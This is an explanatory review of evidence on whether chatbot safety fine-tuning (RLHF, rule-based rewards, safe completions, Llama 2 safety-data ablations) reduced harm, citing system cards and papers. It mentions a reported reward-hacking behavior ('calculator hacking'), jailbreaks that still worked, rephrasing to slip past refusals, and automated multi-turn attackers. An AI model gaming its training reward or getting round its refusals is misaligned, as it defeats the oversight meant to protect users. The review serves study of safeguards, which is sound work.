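# Evidence that routine safety fine-tuning reduced harm from deployed chatbots

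## What safety fine-tuning is, and what would show that it reduced harm

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a chatbot's training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely. It has been standard practice among chatbot makers since 2022. It comes after a much longer stage in which a language model learns only to predict text, and developers usually combine it with the training that teaches the model to follow instructions. Many also add filters to the finished product and ban accounts that break their rules.

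Showing that safety fine-tuning made people safer is much harder than showing that a chatbot refuses more than its predecessor did. It requires evidence that chatbots produce fewer harmful outputs, that less harm happens in the world as a result, and that fine-tuning was the cause rather than something else that changed at the same time. A company can test the first claim with a few thousand prompts, but the second depends on what people do after they close the chat window.

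### From base model to chatbot

A base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer, more questions or abuse, because all of these follow questions somewhere on the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model trained to do what its users ask.

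The first step is training on demonstrations, the simplest form of instruction tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts. Some of the prompts came from customers who used the company's programming interface, and the contractors made up others. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next comes a second network, the reward model, which learns to predict human preferences. For each of some 33,000 prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The reward model gives every response a score, and training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other one in each pair. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

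$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\left(\sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred, and $y_l$ is the less preferred one. The reward model has parameters $\theta$ and gives response $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. $D$ is the collection of human comparisons, and $E$ is an average over it. $K$ is the number of responses ranked for one prompt, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs they form, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the pair's loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher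 and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

In the last step, the instruction-tuned model answers another 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the chatbot to raise its scores. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so training too hard for high scores may produce text that scores well but reads badly. To limit this, at every token (a word or piece of a word) the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's predictions moved away from those of the instruction-tuned version. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

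Nothing in the formula refers to safety. The kinds of answers that contractors rank higher earn higher scores, whether those are refusals or recipes for a bomb. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group of people. They also reported that InstructGPT in most cases followed instructions even where this could lead to harm, which they considered perhaps its greatest limitation. They described such training as one tool in a broader safety ecosystem. The full procedure for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

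Developers trained later models specifically to refuse some requests. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to help fully with a request or to refuse it outright.

### Safeguards outside the model

A refusal that a user sees may not come from the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists safeguards that a developer might use together. Refusal training changes the model itself, while safety classifiers are separate filters. One classifier checks each request before it reaches the model and blocks it if it looks harmful, and another checks the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. Under account enforcement, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning,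 then a ban, and in the worst cases is reported to the police. Identity checks make it harder to return under a new name. The paper's hypothetical developer also pays for jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse) and retrains its models and filters against them every 24 hours.

When a deployed chatbot stops giving some kind of harmful answer, an outside tester usually cannot tell whether fine-tuning or another safety layer stopped it. Safety fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it is included in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company's filters and bans are not. But users of such a model can train the safety behavior away, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) pointed out.

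### The security mindset

The case against relying on this sort of training comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) contrasted engineers, who think about how to make things work, with good security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. He recalled a toy ant farm that came with a card for the buyer to write the address where the ants should be sent. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. Someone who thinks this way reads a law and wonders how to follow its letter while evading its spirit.

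Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), split this skill in two in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). The easier half, which he called ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half is asking what assumptions the system's safety depends on, then redesigning the system to depend on less. For example, an ordinarily paranoid programmer hides a file of passwords, then encrypts it, then hides the key, and could go on to hide seven keys in seven places. But an intruder who can read the first hidden place can probably read the rest. The deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that lets the computer check a password without keeping it, so that a thief who reads the file still cannot log in. On this account, the full security mindset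 means designing a system around explicit reasons why it cannot fail, as well as blocking the attacks that come to mind.

Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about people who copy safety rules without understanding what the rules are for. Many websites require a password to have a capital letter, a digit and a punctuation mark. They accept "Password1!" and reject a long string of random words that is far harder to guess. The rule was meant to make passwords hard to guess, but it only checks which kinds of characters they contain. Yudkowsky described the people behind such login pages as "blindly imitating impressive-looking mistakes they saw elsewhere".

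Schneier was writing about everyday security and Yudkowsky, ultimately, about machines with general intelligence, but the complaint also applies to chatbots. A model that has seen many labeled examples of bad requests might learn what bad requests look like but little about what makes an answer dangerous. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI found a case of this in the company's o3 model, which had refusal training. They gave it two prompts that asked for the same technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that opened by asking how to light the material.

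Safe-completion training, a newer method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the model's answer instead of the user's request. Each answer gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $r = h \cdot s$. Detailed help with a serious crime has $s = 0$, so it gets no reward however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low $h$, so it gets little reward. The model gets the most reward by giving whatever help it safely can, including general information or a pointer to a legitimate route. The method no longer relies on the weak assumption that the wording of a request reveals the intent behind it, but it still assumes that the reward model can recognize a dangerous answer.

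Yudkowsky's deeper point is that an attacker can find failures too rare for random testing to reveal. A system that takes one kilobyte of input has about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. If $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave, random inputs would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the system might find one quickly. A low failure rate on ordinary requests therefore gives little information about what a determined person can extract. He accepted that shallow defenses are often worth having, and that fixing bugs as they appear is a sensible policy for software that cannot destroy anything important. In a comment on the sequel, a reader who had worked in fraud prevention went further, saying that banks knowingly lose some money to fraud every year and may be right not to buy the elaborate protection that security experts recommend.

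The disagreement is partly about whether to measure the worst case or the overall amount of harm. The worst case is what matters for a system where one breach could be catastrophic. But for most of what people ask chatbots, the overall amount matters, and a safeguard that sometimes fails can still reduce it.

### From a harmful answer to harm

Counting it means following a request to its end:

harmful acts = harmful requests × compliance rate × share of answers that are useful × share of users who act on them

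The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfills. Safety fine-tuning is meant to lower this rate, and nearly every test measures it. A lower rate reduces harm proportionally only if the other terms stay the same, and there are reasons to expect that they won't. A product that becomes ten times as popular may receive ten times as many harmful requests. People who give up after one refusal were probably less likely to act than those who rephrase and try again, so refusals may deter the idle and the curious first.

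A count of unsafe answers also doesn't show how useful those answers are for causing harm. Yuan and colleagues had a model grade the severity of unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological weapons and similar dangers. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as having moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

Clymer and colleagues turned the same chain into a formula for large-scale harm by novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than 30,000 dollars. The expected yearly damage with assistant $A$ available is

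$$R(A) = a\,D\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ the damage from a successful one. The curve $f_T(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to put into an attempt, and $p_A(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards enter as lost time. Take an illustrative case: a person who would need 10 days with an unguarded assistant must now spend another 20 finding ways past its refusals. On day 30 that person has the same chance of success that they would otherwise have had on day 10. Damage falls because some people quit before then. The safeguard does not have to be unbreakable, only more tiresome than the attacker is patient. The authors call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and they warn that it fits badly where a handful of requests is enough to do serious damage.

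A user refused by one chatbot can also get the same help from another model or source, which is called displacement. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people each send a chatbot one harmful request, and that safety training cuts the compliance rate from 20% to 2%. The number of harmful answers falls from 2,000 to 200, a drop of 90%. If half of the 1,800 people who are now refused find help elsewhere, then those 900 plus the original 200, or 1,100 people, still get it. The number of people who get help therefore drops by 45%. If nine in ten find it elsewhere, the drop is 9%.

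People who are refused by one chatbot can turn to other sources. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and attributed their low cost largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". How much harm moves to other sources probably varies a great deal with the kind of harm. A professional criminal will try other tools, but someone who gets abuse in reply to an innocent question will not go to a rival product to find more.

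### Which comparison shows what

The base model is the natural baseline for testing whether training made outputs less harmful. This comparison works well for abusive text that nobody requested, but less well for dangerous assistance, because a base model is poor at following any instructions. Ouyang and colleagues noted that making models better at doing what users want also makes them easier to misuse, so instruction tuning can create some of the danger that safety fine-tuning then removes. To isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning, a researcher needs what Clymer and colleagues call a "pre-mitigation" model, which is trained to be helpful and to answer everything. Outsiders can rarely get access to such a model.

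Comparing a product with its earlier version is closer to what users experienced, but a new version usually brings new data, a new design and greater ability along with new safety training. Yuan and colleagues ran both this kind of test and a controlled one, in which two models differed only in the style of their safety training. In the controlled test, human reviewers judged 90% of answers safe under the new method and 87% under the old, which the researchers treated as a match. For the products, GPT-5 and o3, the figures were 90% and 85%. Someone who saw only the product figures might credit the new method with the whole five-point difference. Both tests compared one kind of safety training with another, so they cannot show what safety training achieves over having none.

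Comparing a chatbot with rival products helps assess displacement, because it shows whether users who are refused could turn to another chatbot instead. The comparison is weak evidence that fine-tuning caused any difference in harm, since two companies' chatbots differ in many ways besides fine-tuning.

Measuring harm in the world requires a comparison with people who have no chatbot. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) observes that red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, generally stops as soon as the system produces harmful text. Testers rarely check whether a person could use the text, or what the same person could have done with a search engine. The paper proposes the ratio $U = \text{HAI}/\text{H}$, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it, where the second group keeps its search engines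 and other ordinary tools. A value of 1 means that the model added nothing. The paper also proposes testing the model alone, to see whether the person contributes anything beyond passing on its output. Few studies come close to this design, and the paper reports small samples and missing control groups in existing work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

A fine-tuned chatbot can do less harm than an unguarded one and still leave the world worse off than if the chatbot did not exist. How much harm fine-tuning can prevent depends on what people could already do without the chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse of open models and judged that six had not made a complete case that the models added risk. Accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for instance, was already on the internet. But open image models had made it much easier than earlier tools had for amateurs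 to produce fake sexual images of real people, which clearly harmed the people shown.

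## OpenAI's measurements from GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2022, OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the base model it was built from. Most of the company's later figures compare a chatbot with an earlier one that already had safety training, so the 2022 results come closest to a before-and-after test. Fine-tuning made the model much more useful, but it reduced abusive output only when the prompt included an instruction to avoid it.

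### InstructGPT and obedience

Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence snippets from the web. The model continues each snippet, and the toxicity rate is the share of continuations that a classifier or a human rater judges abusive. The researchers used the Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, as the classifier and had contractors rate the continuations of 1,729 prompts. They tested each model on the snippets alone, then again with an added instruction to be safe and respectful.

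When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. Human ratings agreed with the automatic scores. When the researchers asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Fine-tuning may have taught the model to follow instructions, which would explain all of these results. Both respectful and hateful instructions had more effect on InstructGPT than on GPT-3. Following instructions more closely reduces harm only if the person giving them wants less harm. A company selling a chatbot could put the respectful instruction at the start of every conversation, and its customers would see less abuse. But anyone able to write their own instructions could get more abuse.

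Ouyang and colleagues found that, even without special instructions, InstructGPT gave truthful answers somewhat more often than GPT-3. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information from the source text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On two standard tests of social bias, it was no better than GPT-3. The weak toxicity result probably arose because the training prompts were mostly ordinary customer tasks, which gave OpenAI's contractors few chances to mark down abuse. Carelessness about harm is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI had screened the contractors partly for their ability to spot harmful outputs.

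The results also help explain why this kind of training became routine. Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Fine-tuning took little compute compared with GPT-3's original training, with the demonstration stage using only 4.9 petaflop/s-days. It made the model worse at some standard language tasks, but the researchers recovered most of that loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. They pointed out that developers might not adopt a safety method that made their models noticeably worse. Because this method improved the product and took little extra compute, a company had reason to use it even if it didn't care about toxicity.

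### GPT-4's rule-based rewards

By the time it built GPT-4, OpenAI was training specifically for refusals. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how, after the usual training on human feedback, models could still answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. An early version responded to a question about how to make a bomb with an outline of possible steps. It also refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that cigarettes are harmful. OpenAI attributed such errors partly to gaps in its instructions to contractors.

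To address this, OpenAI added a second source of reward, which it called rule-based reward models. Each is GPT-4 prompted to classify an answer using a written set of rules, so OpenAI could change a rule without training a new network or collecting thousands of new rankings.

OpenAI first gathered prompts, mostly from customers who had agreed to this use, and added others from its red teamers, public collections and its own models. Software and human reviewers then sorted the prompts by the kind of content requested. This produced one set of prompts for harmful content, such as advice on committing crimes, and another that the company knew to be safe.

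The model in training then answers a prompt, and the grader receives the answer along with a human-written rubric. In the simplest version, the grader chooses among four labels: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as evasive or rambling), an answer containing disallowed content, or a safe answer that isn't a refusal. The model earns a reward for refusing prompts from the harmful set and for not refusing prompts from the safe set.

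OpenAI also published a much more detailed rubric with 18 options, labeled A to R. The grader first works out whether the message is a refusal, whether it gives reasons and whether it contains anything harmful. Option A describes a bare refusal, which consists of an apology that starts with "I" followed by a statement that the model can't help. It must not contain the word "we", give a reason or mention safety, the law or OpenAI's policies. Other options separate extremist content presented without context from milder or merely descriptive material. The grader must give its letter before explaining the choice.

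OpenAI added the grader's signal, called the rule-based reward, to the score from the ordinary reward model, and the two could conflict. For example, if the ordinary reward model scores a detailed answer about bombs 2 points above a refusal, because contractors usually preferred detailed answers, the rule-based reward has to favor the refusal by more than 2 points. Otherwise, training will still push the model towards the detailed answer. OpenAI calculated weights large enough to overcome such preferences and rewrote some of the conflicting training data. It also gave the model examples of the refusals it wanted, so that the model would produce some for the grader to reward.

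A model trained this way could still learn to refuse anything that contains an alarming word. To prevent this, OpenAI had its models rewrite harmful requests into what it called boundary prompts, which were as similar as possible to the originals but asked for nothing disallowed. For example, a request for help breaking into a neighbor's house might become a question from someone choosing a lock about how burglars usually get into houses. The rule-based rewards then penalized refusals of the harmless version. Because the two prompts share most of their words, the model has to learn something about how the requests differ.

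Parts of this procedure resemble the website password rules that Yudkowsky mocked. A rule about the word "we" in an apology does nothing to keep anyone safe. But GPT-4 also uses the same rubric to check whether the answer contains harmful content, and the boundary prompts target the usual weakness of rote rules. The rubric writers had to describe good and bad answers well enough for GPT-4 to recognize them, but they didn't have to foresee every request.

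OpenAI developed the method further in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), which breaks a policy down into short propositions that are true or false of a given response. Each proposition is desirable or undesirable depending on the type of response that the request calls for. The paper measures success with two numbers: the share of responses that are not unsafe, $u$, and the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse, $v$. It combines them as an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

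$$F_1 = \frac{2uv}{u+v}$$

A model that refuses everything has $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, so its score is 0. A developer therefore cannot get a good result simply by making the model refuse more.

### What the 82% fall measures

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often when responding to sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. When continuing prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

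The 82% is a relative reduction, measured on prompts that OpenAI chose because they were difficult. It could mean a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. The toxicity rates also can't be combined with those for InstructGPT into a single trend, because Ouyang and colleagues deliberately included more highly toxic snippets than testers normally do. They warned that this inflated their absolute numbers.

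GPT-3.5 had already been trained on human feedback, so the 82% fall leaves out whatever that training achieved. The fall might have been larger against an untuned model. GPT-4 was also more capable than GPT-3.5, so the 82% doesn't measure the effect of safety fine-tuning alone.

For truthfulness, OpenAI did publish the cleaner comparison, between versions of the same model with and without fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the version trained on human feedback did much better. So fine-tuning rather than greater ability produced most of that gain. On multiple-choice exams, the two GPT-4 versions scored about the same on average, which fits the view that such training mainly changes how a model uses knowledge it already has. But fine-tuning also weakened the close match between the base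 model's confidence in its answers and how often it was right.

OpenAI wrote that its models were still "quite brittle" after training on human feedback, before it added rule-based rewards. More than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4 for dangerous behavior, and the company used their findings as training data, for instance to improve refusals of requests to make dangerous chemicals. It had also paid contractors to try to get around the intended behavior and trained on the results. This made the finished model harder to trick, but jailbreaks still worked, including some written to look like the developer's own instructions. OpenAI wrote that fine-tuning changes a model's behavior but does not remove its underlying ability to produce harmful content, and it recommended monitoring for abuse as well.

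### Refusing more accurately

The effect of targeted training is easier to see in a later model, GPT-4o, which accepts and produces speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the report on risks and tests that it published with the model, describes a concern that users could upload a recording and ask who was speaking. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, but to still answer when the words themselves identified the speaker, as with a famous quotation.

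OpenAI tested an early version of GPT-4o and the deployed one. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers to the permitted questions rose from 70% to 83%. In a related test, the model had to refuse to guess things a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence, but could answer carefully about a speaker's accent. Accuracy on that test rose from 60% to 84%. Both versions belonged to the same model family, so a change of base model is a less likely explanation than it was for GPT-4. The model also answered more of the permitted questions, so it had learned to distinguish the two kinds of request better rather than simply becoming more cautious.

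On OpenAI's general safety test for text, 95% of GPT-4o's responses were not unsafe, and the model avoided false refusals 81% of the time. OpenAI then converted the test to speech with a voice generator and got almost the same scores, 93% and 82%, so the safety training on text had carried over to audio.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI began using the reward for safe completions, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, with GPT-5 in August 2025, and applied the method to every model in that family. The examples that a model learns from before reinforcement learning also changed. Yuan and colleagues describe three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless question, a general answer without operational detail to a question on a restricted topic, and a polite refusal that offers an alternative.

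OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse prompts that sought instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act meaningfully easier. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a procedure for stealing a car. If the user explicitly says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information. Yuan and colleagues considered the older policy suitable for GPT-4 in 2023, but thought that newer models could handle finer distinctions.

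OpenAI tested the new safety training method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which could have either an innocent or a harmful purpose, and by 10 points on openly malicious ones. A controlled experiment, in which only the style of safety training differed, also found an improvement on dual-use prompts. But the two versions were about equally safe on malicious prompts, and the new method did slightly worse on those about illicit behavior. Other differences between the products therefore probably account for much of GPT-5's gain on malicious prompts. Another possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that stronger models learn the new method better.

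A change of policy can improve a safety score without any change in behavior, because some answers that used to break the rules are now allowed. The study's human ratings help address this problem because the reviewers used their own sense of what was dangerous and did not see OpenAI's policy. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled experiment, they rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe under the new method. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old model's in 30%. GPT-5 had half as many clearly unsafe responses as o3.

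### Scores on hard prompts

By 2025 OpenAI's models were getting nearly everything right on its standard safety tests, so it introduced a harder set called Production Benchmarks. It built these from real conversations in which its existing models had not responded well. The table gives the share of responses that did not break policy, from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
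|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Harassment | 70.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Violence | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
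| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.1 in seven of the nine categories. Almost all of that improvement came with GPT-5.2, and scores have not risen steadily since. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, six scores fell and three rose, although OpenAI considered most of the falls statistically insignificant. OpenAI also found that the low score for hate came from counting translations of hateful text as failures, though such translations don't violate its policies.

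The way OpenAI chose the prompts also favors newer models. If a test consists of conversations that older models handled badly, a new model may do better just by making different mistakes. OpenAI also warns that the error rates on such conversations do not represent average use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores similar to those of earlier models, except on gore. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, renamed the section on disallowed content "Safe Completions" and the measure the "safe completion rate". Despite the name, a response still passes as long as neither it nor any action the model takes breaks policy, so a flat refusal can pass. OpenAI tests separately for needless refusals. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, across the safety tests, and it refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI ran these tests without the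 finished product's protective filters, so the scores reflect the model's own behavior.

Resistance to jailbreaks has improved more clearly. OpenAI reported that in its tests of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell by about four fifths. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had designed its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check whether Astra had merely learned to recognize familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training.

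Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to Yudkowsky's determined attacker. An automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adjusts its approach, and the model passes only if it resists all $n$ attempts. If the attempts were independent and the model resisted each with probability $q$, it would pass with probability $q^n$. A model that resisted each attempt 99% of the time would have about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

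### Rates in ordinary use

In 2026 OpenAI began estimating how often its models break policy in normal conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next response, and another model checks it for each kind of misbehavior. The share of flagged responses is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same check on the new model's real conversations to test the forecast.

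They applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared the simulation with the hard-prompt tests in the categories where both were available, looking at kinds of misbehavior whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the hard-prompt tests did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Small rises and falls in the table of scores are therefore weak evidence about what users saw.

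The simulations also have errors. For GPT-5.4, the largest error involved "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward in training without properly doing the task. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues say this is partly because many of the rates had barely changed.

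The first of these estimates, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), was that about 47 in every 100,000 responses would violate the harassment policy (99.9534% would not). The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 56 per 100,000 conversation turns, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was 8.6. The drop from 56 to 8.6 may not reflect a real improvement, because OpenAI changed its method so much between those two estimates that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 estimates against real use.

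To compare the two models properly, OpenAI ran both through the new simulation, which predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall for each. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and bad answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Chance could easily explain the changes in all other categories. Those two results are also uncertain, because OpenAI checked many categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes false positives more likely.

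In *GPT-5.6*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the attention to real traffic. He cared little whether someone could trick a model into making a hateful statement, as long as such statements were rare in practice. That standard works better for hate speech than for help with biological weapons.

The sample also leaves out some of the people most likely to cause harm. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, uploaded files and everything sent through the API. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat. The simulation produces only one new response per conversation, so it can't fully show what happens when a refused user rephrases the request.

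Even with this much data, it is hard to attribute a change in these rates to a new model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than when one model replaced another. Changes in what people ask and OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's hidden instructions could explain some of that variation. A low rate can still mean a large number of bad responses. If a chatbot produced a billion responses a day, a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 would amount to 86,000 daily violations of the harassment policy, before any filtering.

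## Open models before and after safety tuning

Outsiders can't repeat most of OpenAI's before-and-after measurements because the company doesn't release the base versions of its recent chatbots. Makers of open-weight models often publish both versions. In 2023, Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, each as a base model and as a fine-tuned chatbot called Llama 2-Chat. Anyone can download such a pair, give both models the same prompts and count the harmful outputs. This is the cleanest comparison available to outsiders because both models went through the same original training and can be tested without a company filter, so any difference must come from the later training.

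That later training usually mixes safety fine-tuning with everything else that turns a base model into an assistant, and companies rarely publish the details. Some companies do little to make their models refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official tuned model from the French company Mistral, complied with about 70% of the clearly harmful requests in a test. Measuring the effect of safety fine-tuning alone requires training the same base model with and without safety examples. Meta did this with Llama 2, and a group of academics did it with Meta's earlier LLaMA.

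### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

Meta deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's original training data, where a classifier rated about 0.2% of documents as probably toxic. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave two main reasons in *Llama 2*: a model that has seen hate speech may be better at detecting it, and heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. The base models were about as toxic as other companies' open models, so the chatbots' safety depended on the tuning that followed.

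Meta used three methods. In the first, supervised safety fine-tuning, annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out a bad answer, then wrote the answer the model should give. Their instructions covered the subject of the prompt, such as crime or unqualified medical advice, and the style of attack, such as role play, misspelling or a false premise. Meta stopped after a few thousand of these demonstrations because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

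Meta then moved to RLHF. Annotators compared several answers to a hostile prompt and chose the safest, and Meta used their choices to train a safety reward model. It kept this separate from the reward model for helpfulness because helpfulness and safety often conflicted. An explanation of how organizers set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

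In the third method, context distillation, the researchers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt and collected the model's answer. They then trained the model to give the same answer without the instruction. InstructGPT had needed this kind of instruction in its prompt, but context distillation builds it into the model, so users can't leave it out.

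Distillation sometimes made good answers worse. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because Republicans are fat and lazy. Without distillation, the model correctly traced the elephant to a cartoon by Thomas Nast, but with distillation it gave a vague lecture about stereotypes. Meta therefore kept a distilled answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

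### With and without safety examples

Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 to see how much safety data mattered. All six used the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. The version with no safety examples is close to Clymer and colleagues' "pre-mitigation" model.

As Meta added safety data, average safety scores rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed about the same. Since only the safety data changed, this is strong evidence that safety fine-tuning caused the improvement. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Meta graded the answers with its own safety reward model. It had built that model from the same kind of human judgments it used in training, so a high score partly shows that the chatbot learned to satisfy those judgments.

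In one example, Meta prompted the model for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. With no safety data in its training, the model gave a list of insults. With 10% of the safety data, it gave the insults but added a reminder not to hurt anyone. With 25%, it first refused, then offered some milder jokes. With 50%, it offered no jokes.

A model can learn to refuse from far fewer examples than Meta used. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions plus 0 to 2,000 safety examples. They took the safety prompts from a public collection of attacks on an Anthropic model and had GPT-3.5 write the answers, most of which were refusals.

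When trained without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. The model's scores on general tests hardly fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.13% with 500. A larger LLaMA model and Falcon 7B, from another developer, showed similar patterns.

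These results suggest that safety fine-tuning takes few resources, but they also show some of the shallowness that its critics expect. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote their safety prompts as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. When they trained on the original questions instead, the model complied with harmful instructions more often, because it had partly learned to refuse a particular kind of phrasing. The researchers tested only direct requests and expected expert attackers to find jailbreaks.

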